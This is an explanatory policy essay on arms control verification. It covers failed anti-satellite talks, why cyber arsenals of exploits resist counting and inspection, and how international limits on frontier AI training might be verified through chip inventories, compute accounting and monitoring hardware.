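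The talks may not have stalled as early as Vaynman and Volpe say, which is well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the thaw between the superpowers. In May 1979 the American secretary of state told the Soviet ambassador that the current round of talks was making progress and that the delegations had begun a joint draft, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow. He had reason to sound hopeful, because he was trying to hurry the Soviets towards a deal before a summit. Still, a joint draft suggests that the technical problems had not yet ended the talks.

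In August 1981 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space. In *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, a memo for the US National Security Council, William Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the performance of the Shuttle *Columbia* might have prompted the offer. He thought the Soviets typically sought arms control when they saw the Americans pulling ahead. If so, Soviet complaints about the Shuttle may have been partly an attempt to hold back the American programme.

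The Reagan administration rejected the Soviet proposals, telling Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It said inspections might help, but giving the Soviets access to American spacecraft could create "an unacceptable risk". Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts almost exactly this combination of problems. A last round of talks in the late 1980s also failed, while the same two governments were agreeing on detailed inspections of missiles.

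But Reagan rejected limits primarily because of their potential impact on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme to build defences against missiles, according to the University of Oslo's summary of the historian Aaron Bateman's work on declassified documents. A government with that motive would have stressed the difficulty of verification whether or not it could be overcome. The Carter talks are better evidence because Carter wanted a ban, and his officials still expected verifying one to be extremely difficult.

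### How far the theory reaches

The claim that agreement is close to impossible rests on only five episodes, and one of them produced a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and possessing biological weapons. Its drafters left out inspections because the Soviet Union would have found them too intrusive, and the Soviets went on to run a large secret programme. Vaynman and Volpe rate the case as only "moderate" support for their theory and suggest that no treaty might have been better.

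The comparison with chemical weapons is more awkward. Vaynman and Volpe give modern biotechnology and chemical technology the same scores, since both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals in the more hopeful group, because the chemical industry came to accept inspections in the 1990s while the biotechnology industry opposed them. That history is plausible, but it means they had to know how the negotiations had gone before they could assign the zone. They also count the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, as strong support for a prediction of close inspection over a narrow range of activities. The protocol was narrow, but it had no inspections.

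A technology can also change zones. Rockets became easier to limit around 1970, at about the time satellites became harder to limit. Military drones were easy to tell apart from civilian ones until American regulators began licensing commercial drones in 2006. A poor score therefore reflects how states currently use a technology, and a government that kept its nuclear forces on separate, recognisable systems might improve the score for those systems.

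AI is not among the 29 episodes because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, such as electricity and satellite navigation. They had good reason, since nobody had seriously tried to limit most of these, and including them would have made the theory look stronger than it was. But it means their forecast that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" extrapolates from weapons to something they chose not to count as one. The forecast is a reasonable guess for software that looks the same in a bank and a missile battery, but it is weaker for the largest training runs if Daley is right that these are visible industrial events.

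Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, sorts technologies by a simpler rule. Some, such as aircraft and nuclear fission, are kinetic and have physical effects directly. Others, such as computer networks, are non-kinetic and do harm only through the hardware they connect to. She finds that states have made binding treaties about some kinetic technologies but only informal arrangements for the rest. Her rule and Vaynman and Volpe's both predict that cyber weapons and AI will be hard to limit, so the failures so far are not evidence for one rule over the other. The two rules differ on biology and space, which both have treaties. Dumbacher classes them as kinetic, while Vaynman and Volpe put them in the dead zone.

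### Restraint that nobody could verify

All of this assumes that a state will not limit a weapon unless it can check that its rival has done so too. Lamberth and Scharre give verification a smaller role in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, where they ask whether states want a limit and whether they could keep it. States want one when a weapon seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising and has little military value. They have banned poison gas but kept nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering, because nuclear weapons are so useful to them.

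States' ability to keep a limit depends on how clear it is, whether they control their own forces well enough to comply, whether they can verify that others are complying, and how many countries must join. Complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Accidents can also destroy a rule. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, until German aircraft hit central London by mistake in August 1940. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler ordered the Blitz.

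Several limits have held without formal inspections. The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions rely on members being open about destroying their stocks. The ban on blinding lasers forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. This rule concerns a laser's purpose rather than its power or any other feature an inspector could measure, and Lamberth and Scharre judge that it has succeeded so far. They also say that the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War with no formal agreement. The two governments showed some restraint on anti-satellite weapons even though their negotiators failed to agree on written limits.

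On this account, states comply mostly because they fear the other side will respond in kind. The political scientist James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Fear of reprisal can restrain states without anyone counting weapons, but only if the victim can notice a violation and know who committed it.

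These examples show that counting is not always necessary, but not that verification is unimportant. Lamberth and Scharre call the ability to verify essential if an agreement is to last, though this is hard to reconcile with some of their own cases. The most likely explanation is that armies could do without blinding lasers, so nobody had much to gain by cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a deal needs less monitoring when the temptation to cheat is weak. Signatories might have to give up more under a promise to spare an enemy's nuclear command systems because, as Klare notes, the major powers plan to strike command centres at the start of a conventional war.

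### Limiting behaviour instead

Vaynman and Volpe reach a conclusion similar to Klare's, suggesting that states may do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities for technologies in the dead zone. A state would then need to observe the effects of its rival's actions, without inspecting its rival's capabilities. For example, Townsend's *Moving Beyond an ASAT Testing Ban* recounts that in 2022 the United States announced a voluntary commitment not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite weapons. The commitment does not require it to give up any weapon or let anyone inspect a spacecraft.

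Vaynman and Volpe admit that this approach lets a state respond to a violation only after the damage is done. They think this may be tolerable because the approach avoids some of the problems of inspection. A government can tolerate discovering a forbidden satellite test afterwards, but it is much less clear that it could tolerate discovering an attack on its nuclear warning system that way, because it might start responding before anyone had worked out what the attacker intended.

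## Why is a cyber arsenal so hard to count?

Vaynman and Volpe score "cyber weapons" as a single technology, but a state needs several different things to attack a computer network: a flaw in the target's software or hardware, an exploit that takes advantage of the flaw, access to that network, a payload (the code that does the spying or the damage), and people who can make these work together. An inspector would face a different problem with each.

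### The parts of a cyber weapon

The attack on Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz with the malicious software Stuxnet needed software flaws, a way into the plant, and a payload. The attackers used zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). According to *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* (Roguski, 2021), they infected an employee's private computer through deceptive emails, and the employee unknowingly carried the code into the plant on a USB stick. The payload disrupted the plant's machinery by changing how the computers that controlled it worked.

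In the SolarWinds operation, by contrast, the attackers hid their code in updates that a software company sent to its customers. Delivery methods vary this much because attackers fit them to the target, and most are ordinary uses of computers. As Euronews (2024) points out, states can't ban USB sticks the way they can ban landmines.

| Part | What an inspector might try to count | Why the count would mislead |
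|---|---|---|
| Flaw | Flaws that the state knows about and has not reported | The flaw is in products that everyone uses. The state holds only the knowledge of it. |
| Exploit | Distinct pieces of exploit code | Copies cost nothing, and anyone who reads the code can defend against it. |
| Access | Foreign networks that the state has already entered | Much of the evidence is on the victims' computers, and spies need the same access. |
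| Payload | Programs that can disrupt or damage a system | Many work on only one kind of target, and programmers can write more. |
| People | Staff of cyber commands and intelligence agencies | Defenders have the same skills, and a headcount does not measure skill. |

Access is the part of a cyber arsenal least like a missile, because the attacker may keep it on the victim's territory. *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2017) cites reports from 2009 that China and Russia had entered the American electricity grid and left behind software that could disrupt it. American inspectors visiting a Chinese or Russian military base could have missed this software. The grid's operators had a better chance of finding it, but they would then have deleted it, which would have removed it from the count at once.

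People are easier to count, because governments publish some staff numbers and budgets, and a large headquarters is hard to hide. Computer Weekly remarks that limits like those on missiles would not really be possible unless Washington and Moscow agreed to cap the number of hackers joining their intelligence agencies. But a cap would also cover the people who defend hospitals and banks from attack, and a government could evade it by moving its best attackers to a contractor.

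Experts disagree about how much organisation a cyber attack requires. One expert interviewed for *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter, 2023) said that a chemical weapons programme needs factories and hundreds or thousands of tonnes of agent, whereas on the cyber side "it could literally be one laptop". In *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice* (2026), Benincasa describes something much larger. He adopts a scheme that divides a cyber capability into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and the people include linguists, planners and legal advisers as well as programmers. Both descriptions can be right, because one person with a laptop can write an exploit, but a state that wants to disrupt a rival's air defences on a chosen day probably needs the whole organisation. Intelligence agencies can see some of that organisation but not what it can do.

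### What happens when an inspector looks

Because code is so easy to copy, a treaty would have to limit distinct exploits rather than copies. Negotiators would need a rule for telling one exploit from another. A single flaw may affect several products, and an exploit that works on all of them could count as one weapon or several. The SALT negotiators settled a similar question by counting each launcher as one missile, but both sides could see the launchers.

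Another expert pointed out that deleted code may survive on a backup system. Other parties can also recover the code from an attack and use it themselves.

Roguski's main objection is that an inspector would have to read a file to confirm that it was an exploit. Once other states know the code, they can repair their systems and update their security software to detect it, which makes the weapon useless. Under New START, inspectors could count warheads even when the hosts had covered them. The nearest thing to a cover for code is a hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from a file and that does not reveal the contents. But an inspector could not tell from a hash whether the file was an exploit. A demonstration on a test computer would prove more, but it would also show which product had the flaw.

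The same problem weakens deterrence. A government can parade a missile to frighten an enemy, but describing the flaw it plans to exploit with a cyber weapon would tell the enemy what to fix. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni concludes that using a cyber weapon may be the only credible way to reveal it without first making it worthless.

A software company can also shrink a state's cyber arsenal without meaning to, by patching a flaw that the state's exploits depend on. Those exploits may stop working overnight against a careful target, but many organisations install patches late, so attackers go on using flaws that have already been patched. The same exploit may therefore fail against a country's air force and still work against its water companies.

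Finally, a count of exploits or of access would include the tools of espionage. An intruder who breaks into a network to read its files can often use the same access to wreck it, and may need only a different payload. A limit on intrusions would take away a means of spying, whereas the SALT missile agreements protected an important one by forbidding the parties to interfere with each other's satellites.

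### How long does an exploit last?

The best-known attempt to quantify a stock of exploits is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group of researchers. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, although a quarter did not last much beyond eighteen months. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stock within a year.

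The average life describes how long an exploit could have been useful, not how long anyone used it. The NATO Association of Canada infers from the roughly seven-year figure that exploits tend to sit unused for long periods, so government stockpiles expose citizens to risk for years rather than months. The 5.7% figure compares a private stock with publicly known flaws, so it does not show how often two governments secretly hold the same flaw. That overlap could be larger, partly because brokers sell some exploits to several customers, according to CFR's *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*.

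Suppose a state truthfully declares 100 zero-day exploits under a treaty. At RAND's rate, outsiders will expose about six of them in the first year, and software updates will make others useless even if nobody finds the flaw. Meanwhile, the state will discover or buy replacements. An inspector who finds 90 exploits a year later cannot tell whether the other ten expired or were hidden. Sampling could not settle this either, because it needs a complete list to draw from.

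The parties could notify each other of every loss, as they did under New START when they moved or eliminated a missile. But a notice about a lost exploit could reveal secrets that a notice about a scrapped missile would not. If a state reported one exploit fewer on the day after a software company issued a patch, its rival could guess which flaw the state had been using and search its own records for break-ins that used it.

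RAND's figures come from a period when people did most of the searching, and AI has since made flaws much easier to find. Others are therefore probably finding a government's secret flaws more often than in 2017, especially if searchers everywhere use the same few AI models and these tend to turn up the same flaws. The true rate may now be well above RAND's 5.7%. But a government can use the same models to replace the flaws it loses, and it may need fewer secret ones if people find flaws faster than they can repair them.

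A ceiling of, say, 100 exploits would therefore mean something different in 2026 than in 2017, even if both sides kept to it.

### Technical obstacles and political ones

Borghard and Lonergan anticipated this in 2018, when they were research fellows at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. They gave four reasons why no cyber arms control agreement existed. Two are familiar problems with counting, namely that strength is hard to compare and monitoring is intrusive. Another is that governments cannot predict the military effects of new techniques. Nuclear innovations took a long time to develop and rivals could often observe them, which gave governments time to adjust their agreements. New cyber techniques can appear with almost no warning, so an agreement might be out of date before it took effect, or might restrict something nobody meant to restrict.

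Their remaining obstacle is enforcement. A state that suffers a violation has to identify the culprit with enough confidence to act, convince the other parties to the treaty, and find a proportionate response. It may discover the violation only after a long delay, and may then lack the tools or access to reply in kind. Economic or military punishment is possible, but a government may struggle to decide how much of either fits damage that occurred only inside computers. A treaty that forbids certain attacks without counting anything faces this obstacle just as much.

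Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter tested such arguments against expert opinion. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts from several fields using a prepared set of questions, and labelled each relevant passage in the transcripts by theme, such as "dual use", "verification" or "attribution". They also used the interviews for a second project on whether methods from the treaty banning chemical weapons could work in cyberspace.

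The experts raised states' lack of political will and the lack of agreed definitions much more often than any other theme. They treated political will as more central than the academic literature did. One said that governments were still "in the exploration mode", finding out what cyber tools could do for them, and would expect rivals to sign a treaty and cheat. The experts tended to raise verification and dual use later, when discussing how an agreement would work in practice. *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023), a dissertation that reprints the study, develops this pattern into a distinction between problems built into cyberspace and problems that arise in making an agreement.

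The tally shows what the experts talked about, which is not quite the same as what matters most. The questions may also have influenced it by prompting experts to name obstacles. The appendix by Reinhold and colleagues shows that interviewers asked about the main challenges, and asked anyone who thought cyber arms control impossible about the "unsolvable problems". The experts disagreed about which obstacles were permanent, though, and the study describes one that had shrunk. Ten years earlier, many people had thought it nearly impossible to work out who was behind a cyberattack, but by 2023 investigators did so regularly.

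Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zürich, restated the case in May 2026 and reached a similar view of politics. Three of his four obstacles (comparing strength, verifying compliance and enforcing it) match Borghard and Lonergan's. His fourth is political willingness rather than unpredictable effects, since governments would have to accept limits on activities central to their routine spying. If he is right, even a perfect method of counting exploits would not be enough to produce a treaty, because governments would not want their exploits counted.

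He looks instead to disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw so that it can issue a patch. Each government can decide to do this for itself, without a treaty. But it is hard to tell how much any government discloses. Roguski, citing 2016 testimony by the head of US Cyber Command, writes that even states with disclosure policies report only around 90% of the flaws they discover. The percentage alone doesn't show how many flaws a government keeps. A government that found 500 would be keeping 50, and one that found 5,000 would be keeping 500, presumably the most useful ones. Roguski also quotes an American official who described calls for immediate disclosure as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

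Complete disclosure would not end cyberattacks. Benincasa acknowledges that attackers could still trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with a supplier's products.

### Finding the exploits that rivals share

*EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system for shrinking the stockpiles without requiring governments to declare them. It would let governments discover which flaws they both hold while keeping all the others secret. The reasoning is that every secret flaw also endangers its owner's own computers. If a rival knows about the flaw too, it has lost much of its value as a weapon, and the owner has more reason to report it and get it fixed.

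For this to work, two governments that find the same flaw independently have to describe it in the same way, so each fills in a short standard form with the type of weakness, the product and the name of the faulty function in the code. If the form requires too much detail, two descriptions of the same flaw may not match, which Reinhold and colleagues consider tolerable. Too little detail could make different flaws match, which is much worse because it could lead a government to give up a secret that nobody else had.

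Their first prototype turned each description of a flaw into a hash and stored it in a shared record, of which every government had a copy. If two hashes matched, they represented the same flaw. But there are few enough plausible descriptions that a government could generate them in bulk, hash each one and compare the results with its copy. It could then discover the flaws its rivals had recorded without their knowledge.

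The improved design uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to one another.

1. Each government enters its hashed descriptions, along with two secret keys for every flaw. One key means "somebody else has this" and the other means "only you have this".
2. It fills the rest of its list with random dummy entries, so that the length of the list does not reveal how many flaws it holds.
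3. The governments' computers jointly compare the lists and release one key for each entry.
4. Everyone sees the keys, but only the government that entered a key knows what it means and which flaw it belongs to.

If two governments each hold 100 flaws and have six in common, each learns which six the other also has. They can report those six to the software makers, leaving each government with 94. With more than two participants, a government does not learn which of the others has the same flaw.

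ExTRUST therefore avoids showing an exploit to an inspector, but it does so by hiding the size of the arsenal, and it cannot enforce a ceiling. The comparison does not show that a government has entered everything it holds, and a match does not oblige anyone to report the flaw. Reinhold and colleagues also note that a government could enter a flaw it had only guessed at, to make a rival believe the secret was out. Concealing the lists does not in itself prevent this. A match might even encourage a government to use an exploit quickly, before the other holder reports it.

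These weaknesses matter less if the aim is only to get some dangerous flaws repaired. AI may also have made the idea more useful since 2023, because governments that search with similar tools are likely to find more flaws in common.

### Defining intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 states on exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, has already had to define a kind of cyber weapon. According to the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* (2024), it emerged after 2010 that companies, several of them European, had sold surveillance technology to governments that used it against journalists and activists. In 2013, on the initiative of France and Britain, the members added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled exports.

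The definition covers software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program carry out outside instructions. The members controlled the products used to create, install and operate intrusion software, but not the software itself, because a victim might otherwise have broken the rules by travelling abroad with an infected phone.

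When the United States set out to apply the rule in 2015, security researchers objected that it was too vague and would cover their own work. The specialists companies hire to test their defences need tools that fit the same definition. American officials had also suggested that they might use the rule to regulate the trade in zero-days, so researchers worried that it could restrict them from telling a foreign software maker about a flaw. Technology companies and human rights groups joined their campaign. In 2016 and 2017 the members clarified the terms and added exemptions that depend on the user's intention, such as those for people reporting a flaw or responding to an attack.

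The members had tried to define a weapon by what it does to a computer, but they ended up having to ask why someone was using it. A licensing office can put that question to an exporter and check the customer. An inspector in a military building full of intrusion software would be told it was all for defence and might be unable to prove otherwise. Export control also requires less of governments than arms control would. Members restrict what their companies sell abroad, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and none has to give up its own tools. Roguski observes that the security interests that make governments willing to stop intrusion software from spreading also make them unwilling to limit what they hold themselves.

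### Would a ban on certain uses avoid these problems?

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argues for a binding treaty on cyber war but agrees with the sceptics that limits on possession would be impractical, because nobody can clearly define a cyber weapon before it is deployed. Her treaty would instead restrict use, for example by banning the first use of cyber weapons or attacks on certain targets. It would clearly separate permitted acts from forbidden ones, so a government that broke it would also reveal something about its intentions.

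To help identify violators, she proposes a joint body modelled on the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That network is to have 337 facilities, which send data to Vienna, where experts analyse it for all member states. A similar body for cyberattacks would help countries that cannot investigate attacks themselves. Its findings might also be more widely believed than a single government's, particularly after the United States went to war over Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist.

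This is a good answer to the part of Borghard and Lonergan's enforcement problem that involves convincing other states. It is weaker on speed, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni accepts that a reliable investigation takes time and that political events may overtake it. The comparison with nuclear tests also understates how hard it is to get evidence of a cyberattack. Instruments abroad can detect an underground explosion, but much of the evidence of a cyberattack is held by the victim or by intelligence agencies, who may refuse to hand it over.

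The Stimson Center likewise recommends regulating behaviour and its outcomes rather than technology, through a set of smaller agreements on particular threats. This largely deals with the problems of definition and rapid change, because a rule against cutting off a city's water applies whether the attacker uses an old exploit, a new one or a stolen password. The approach also makes relative strength less important, since the parties can keep unequal arsenals. But the Stimson Center warns that these agreements will be less effective if states have no incentive to comply.

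A ban on only destructive attacks would also reduce Benincasa's political obstacle, because a government could accept it and continue to spy. But intrusions would remain legal, and a state that finds one may have to respond before it knows whether the intruder came to spy or to attack.

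## Can any part of AI be counted?

A software update can enable an armed drone to recognise a new kind of target without changing its airframe, sensors or warhead. An inspector's photographs from before and after the update would look the same, so counting drones does not show what their software lets them do.

Reading the software would not settle the matter either. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no line in it lists the targets it will select. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept. Tests show only how a model behaved in the situations the testers thought of, and a war will produce others. Inspectors would have no equivalent of the neutron detector that could tell an SS-20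 from an SS-25.

Fujimoto and Benz add two differences between nuclear weapons and AI, both from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead AI development. AI also advances so quickly that it may have changed significantly by the time diplomats finish negotiating.

### Is counting AI a category error?

In July 2025 the United States and China each published a statement of its aims for AI. Dodge and Hochberg argue that both governments made the category error of treating AI as weapons to count and cap. (The charge is odd in the American case, since they also describe Washington as committed to winning a race, which is hardly a plan to cap anything.)

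Their argument works well against counting models, but less well against counting what goes into them. Anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them, and one copy can do thousands of different jobs. But Dodge and Hochberg themselves call chips and chipmaking tools chokepoints that the United States can use against its rivals. If customs officers can stop a chip at a border, an inspector can presumably count it in a building.

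A better objection is that people already get around controls on chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services, which let a customer in one country run programs on chips in another. A government could use both methods to cheat on a treaty. But these are failures of export controls, which the buyer's government has no duty to help enforce. A treaty would give it that duty and might let inspectors visit.

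### What a large training run needs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that many proposals for governing AI treat advanced chips as the equivalent of the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. They do so because chips are hard to do without and hard to hide in large numbers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes chips and data centres as the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint.

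The size of that footprint can be estimated for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report a run. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work by one chip, or nearly 8,000 years. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the run draws about 45 megawatts (MW).

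A government would struggle to hide a new 45 MW installation from satellites and its electricity supplier. But companies now plan one-gigawatt sites, more than twenty times as large. On the same assumptions, such a site would have about 714,000 chips and could finish the run in four days, so a foreign government that can see the building can't tell whether the run took place.

The footprint also shrinks as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with a third of the operations, it needs a third of the chips:

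| Efficiency | Operations needed | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Three times better | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 15 MW |
| Nine times better | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 MW |

Faster chips would further reduce the number needed. The research group Epoch AI estimates the effect of better software, separately from that of more computing, by comparing the trend in models' capabilities with the computing used to train them.

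The comparison with uranium is weakest here, because the amount of uranium in a bomb depends mostly on physics and better programming cannot cut it by two-thirds. If a treaty capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, a developer could stay within the cap after a threefold gain in training efficiency and still produce a model that would once have taken 3 × 10²⁶. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore says that a ceiling on training computation will not pause AI development, even if it is lower than what developers commonly use.

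Governments could lower the ceiling as efficiency improves, but they would soon be monitoring ordinary businesses. They could instead restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. But research needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to look for people and ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests interviewing high-risk researchers, collecting published papers (as the IAEA does for nuclear science) and searching premises and computers, perhaps with a warrant approved by an international judge. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on even a few inspections a year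 for nuclear tests. It is hard to imagine governments accepting searches of laboratories and laptops unless they were far more frightened of AI than they are now.

### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a state's declared uses of chips comply with the rules, and that it has no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. The paper's methods cover uses that involve thousands of chips running for several months. Two more threefold gains would bring the run in the table above down to about 400 chips, below that scale.

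The search for undeclared uses starts with an inventory of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could begin without new technology by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centres, partly because few firms make advanced chips, so monitors could follow the chips from the factory. The INF Treaty's monitors similarly watched the gates of missile plants.

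Inspectors can sample chips from an inventory, which they cannot do with exploits. Suppose a state has declared a million numbered chips and secretly moved 32,000 of them to another site for a hidden training run. An inspector who asks to see 100 chips picked at random from the list has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If the run needs only 10,700 chips, the chance falls to about 66%, and the inspector would have to check about 300 chips to get back to 96%. Checking that many chips takes little effort compared with opening missiles. As with missiles, though, sampling cannot find anything that was never on the list, such as smuggled chips or chips made in a secret factory.

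Chips could also report their own location. A chip would reply to messages from servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was near the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it to show that the reply came from the right chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make another machine reply in its place, so this method depends on chips that can resist tampering by a government with plenty of money and time.

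### Checking what the chips do

An inventory shows where the chips are, but not whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this, called "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator records what its chips have done and shows that too little chip time is unaccounted for to allow a violation.

On the gigawatt site above, the illustrative run would take 4.5% of the chip time available in 90 days. Records that account for 90% of that time cannot rule out the run, and the operator would have to account for more than 95.5%. After a threefold gain in efficiency, the run would take only 1.5% of the time, raising the requirement to more than 98.5%. Larger sites need more accurate records because the same run would take a smaller share of their chip time.

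Operators could falsify their records, so inspectors need ways to check them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six, which they call layers because each could in principle verify compliance on its own and make up for weaknesses in the others:

- **Features built into the chips** could log what each chip ran and sign the log, which engineers call attestation.
- **Network taps** could copy the data that chips send one another, and inspectors could check whether the data fit the declared work.
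- **Sensors**, such as power meters, could estimate how much work the chips did in total, while inspectors repeated parts of the declared work to see whether they got the same result.
- **Whistleblower programmes** could encourage and protect staff who report violations.
- **Interviews** with staff could expose inconsistent accounts.
- **National intelligence agencies** could look for violations by spying, as they do now.

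The layers that rely on people need little new technology, and there are precedents for them. But nobody knows in advance how many employees a cheating state would have to trust, or how loyal they would be. The chip features could reveal the most, but they are the hardest to secure, since a government would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. Network taps and sensors could be fitted to existing machines, so inspectors would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.

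One of Scher and Thiergart's ideas requires no access to code. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas sending a written answer to a customer requires very little data. Inspectors could let an operator connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could then serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. An inspector would mostly have to check the wiring, which is much closer to counting missile silos than to reading software.

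Most of this does not exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that ran Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that started work only when both parties had approved it. The enclave slowed the model by less than 5%, but rewriting the model to run entirely on published code proved too large a job, so the other party could not inspect everything that ran. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report, the record of what the enclave was running. A friendly evaluator accepted these terms, but the Chinese government would have little reason to take an American company's word about an American model, and the US government would be in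 the same position with a Chinese company.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimates that with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. They would need special-purpose hardware in the data centres and one data centre that all parties trusted, where they could run checks on private data. In 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending that somebody build the first fully verifiable data centre.

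### Why better monitoring may not bring agreement closer

Daley doubts that engineering alone will produce a treaty. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would receive narrow reports on chip use, compare them with the inventory and ask for access when it found discrepancies. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

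This arrangement would have to work fast. If declarations came twice a year, as under New START, a 90-day training run could begin and end between them. Daley points out that discovering a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants monitoring during the run and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

But continuous monitoring produces a lot of data, and even simple figures can reveal secrets. Regular totals of chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers. It could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between assurance and secrecy, but Daley thinks that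 with AI the trade-off feeds on itself:

1. A government fears that its rival will learn too much from the data, so it restricts what it hands over.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that the government is complying.
3. Politicians and officials whose approval the agreement needs point to this doubt and demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the original fear worse.

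Improvements in AI can speed up the cycle. Better analysis lets a monitor detect more from limited data but also infer more about everything else, which gives the monitored government a reason to release even less.

Daley recommends "filterability". Under this approach, monitors would collect information in a form that separates evidence of compliance from other secrets, and the monitored government could check what they took, kept and passed on. For example, the covers used under New START hid a warhead's design but not the number of warheads. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six limited verification tasks for AI, but Daley says this does not show that a whole treaty could withstand a hostile state.

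He also wants American and Chinese specialists to test monitoring systems together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

He infers this loop from nuclear history, and nobody has yet observed it in a negotiation about AI. It also need not last forever. Washington and Moscow had similar fears about missile inspections and overcame them in the 1980s by agreeing to narrower access. But supporters of compute agreements should worry that training methods will change much more during negotiations than missiles did.

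### What a count of training computation misses

A developer could spread a training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites that each have about 5,000 chips and draw about 7 MW. Seven of these would be enough for the illustrative run if slow connections between them did not waste much of the work, and three would be enough after a threefold gain in efficiency. Without a treaty, developers would probably prefer a few large data centres because they are more convenient. A treaty would give anyone trying to evade it a reason to use small sites, so today's large, visible data centres are a poor guide to what inspectors would have to find. The sites could also belong to different firms in different countries, each of which could truthfully say that it had done nothing above the threshold.

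A second gap is the computation that developers use after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better when they work for longer. A model that produces a hundred times as much intermediate text before each answer uses roughly a hundred times as much computation, without a new training run. Daley notes that this extra computation can add new capabilities. The power it draws may look much like that of a data centre serving its customers.

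For these reasons Daley defends training computation as a useful sign for now but not a permanent one.

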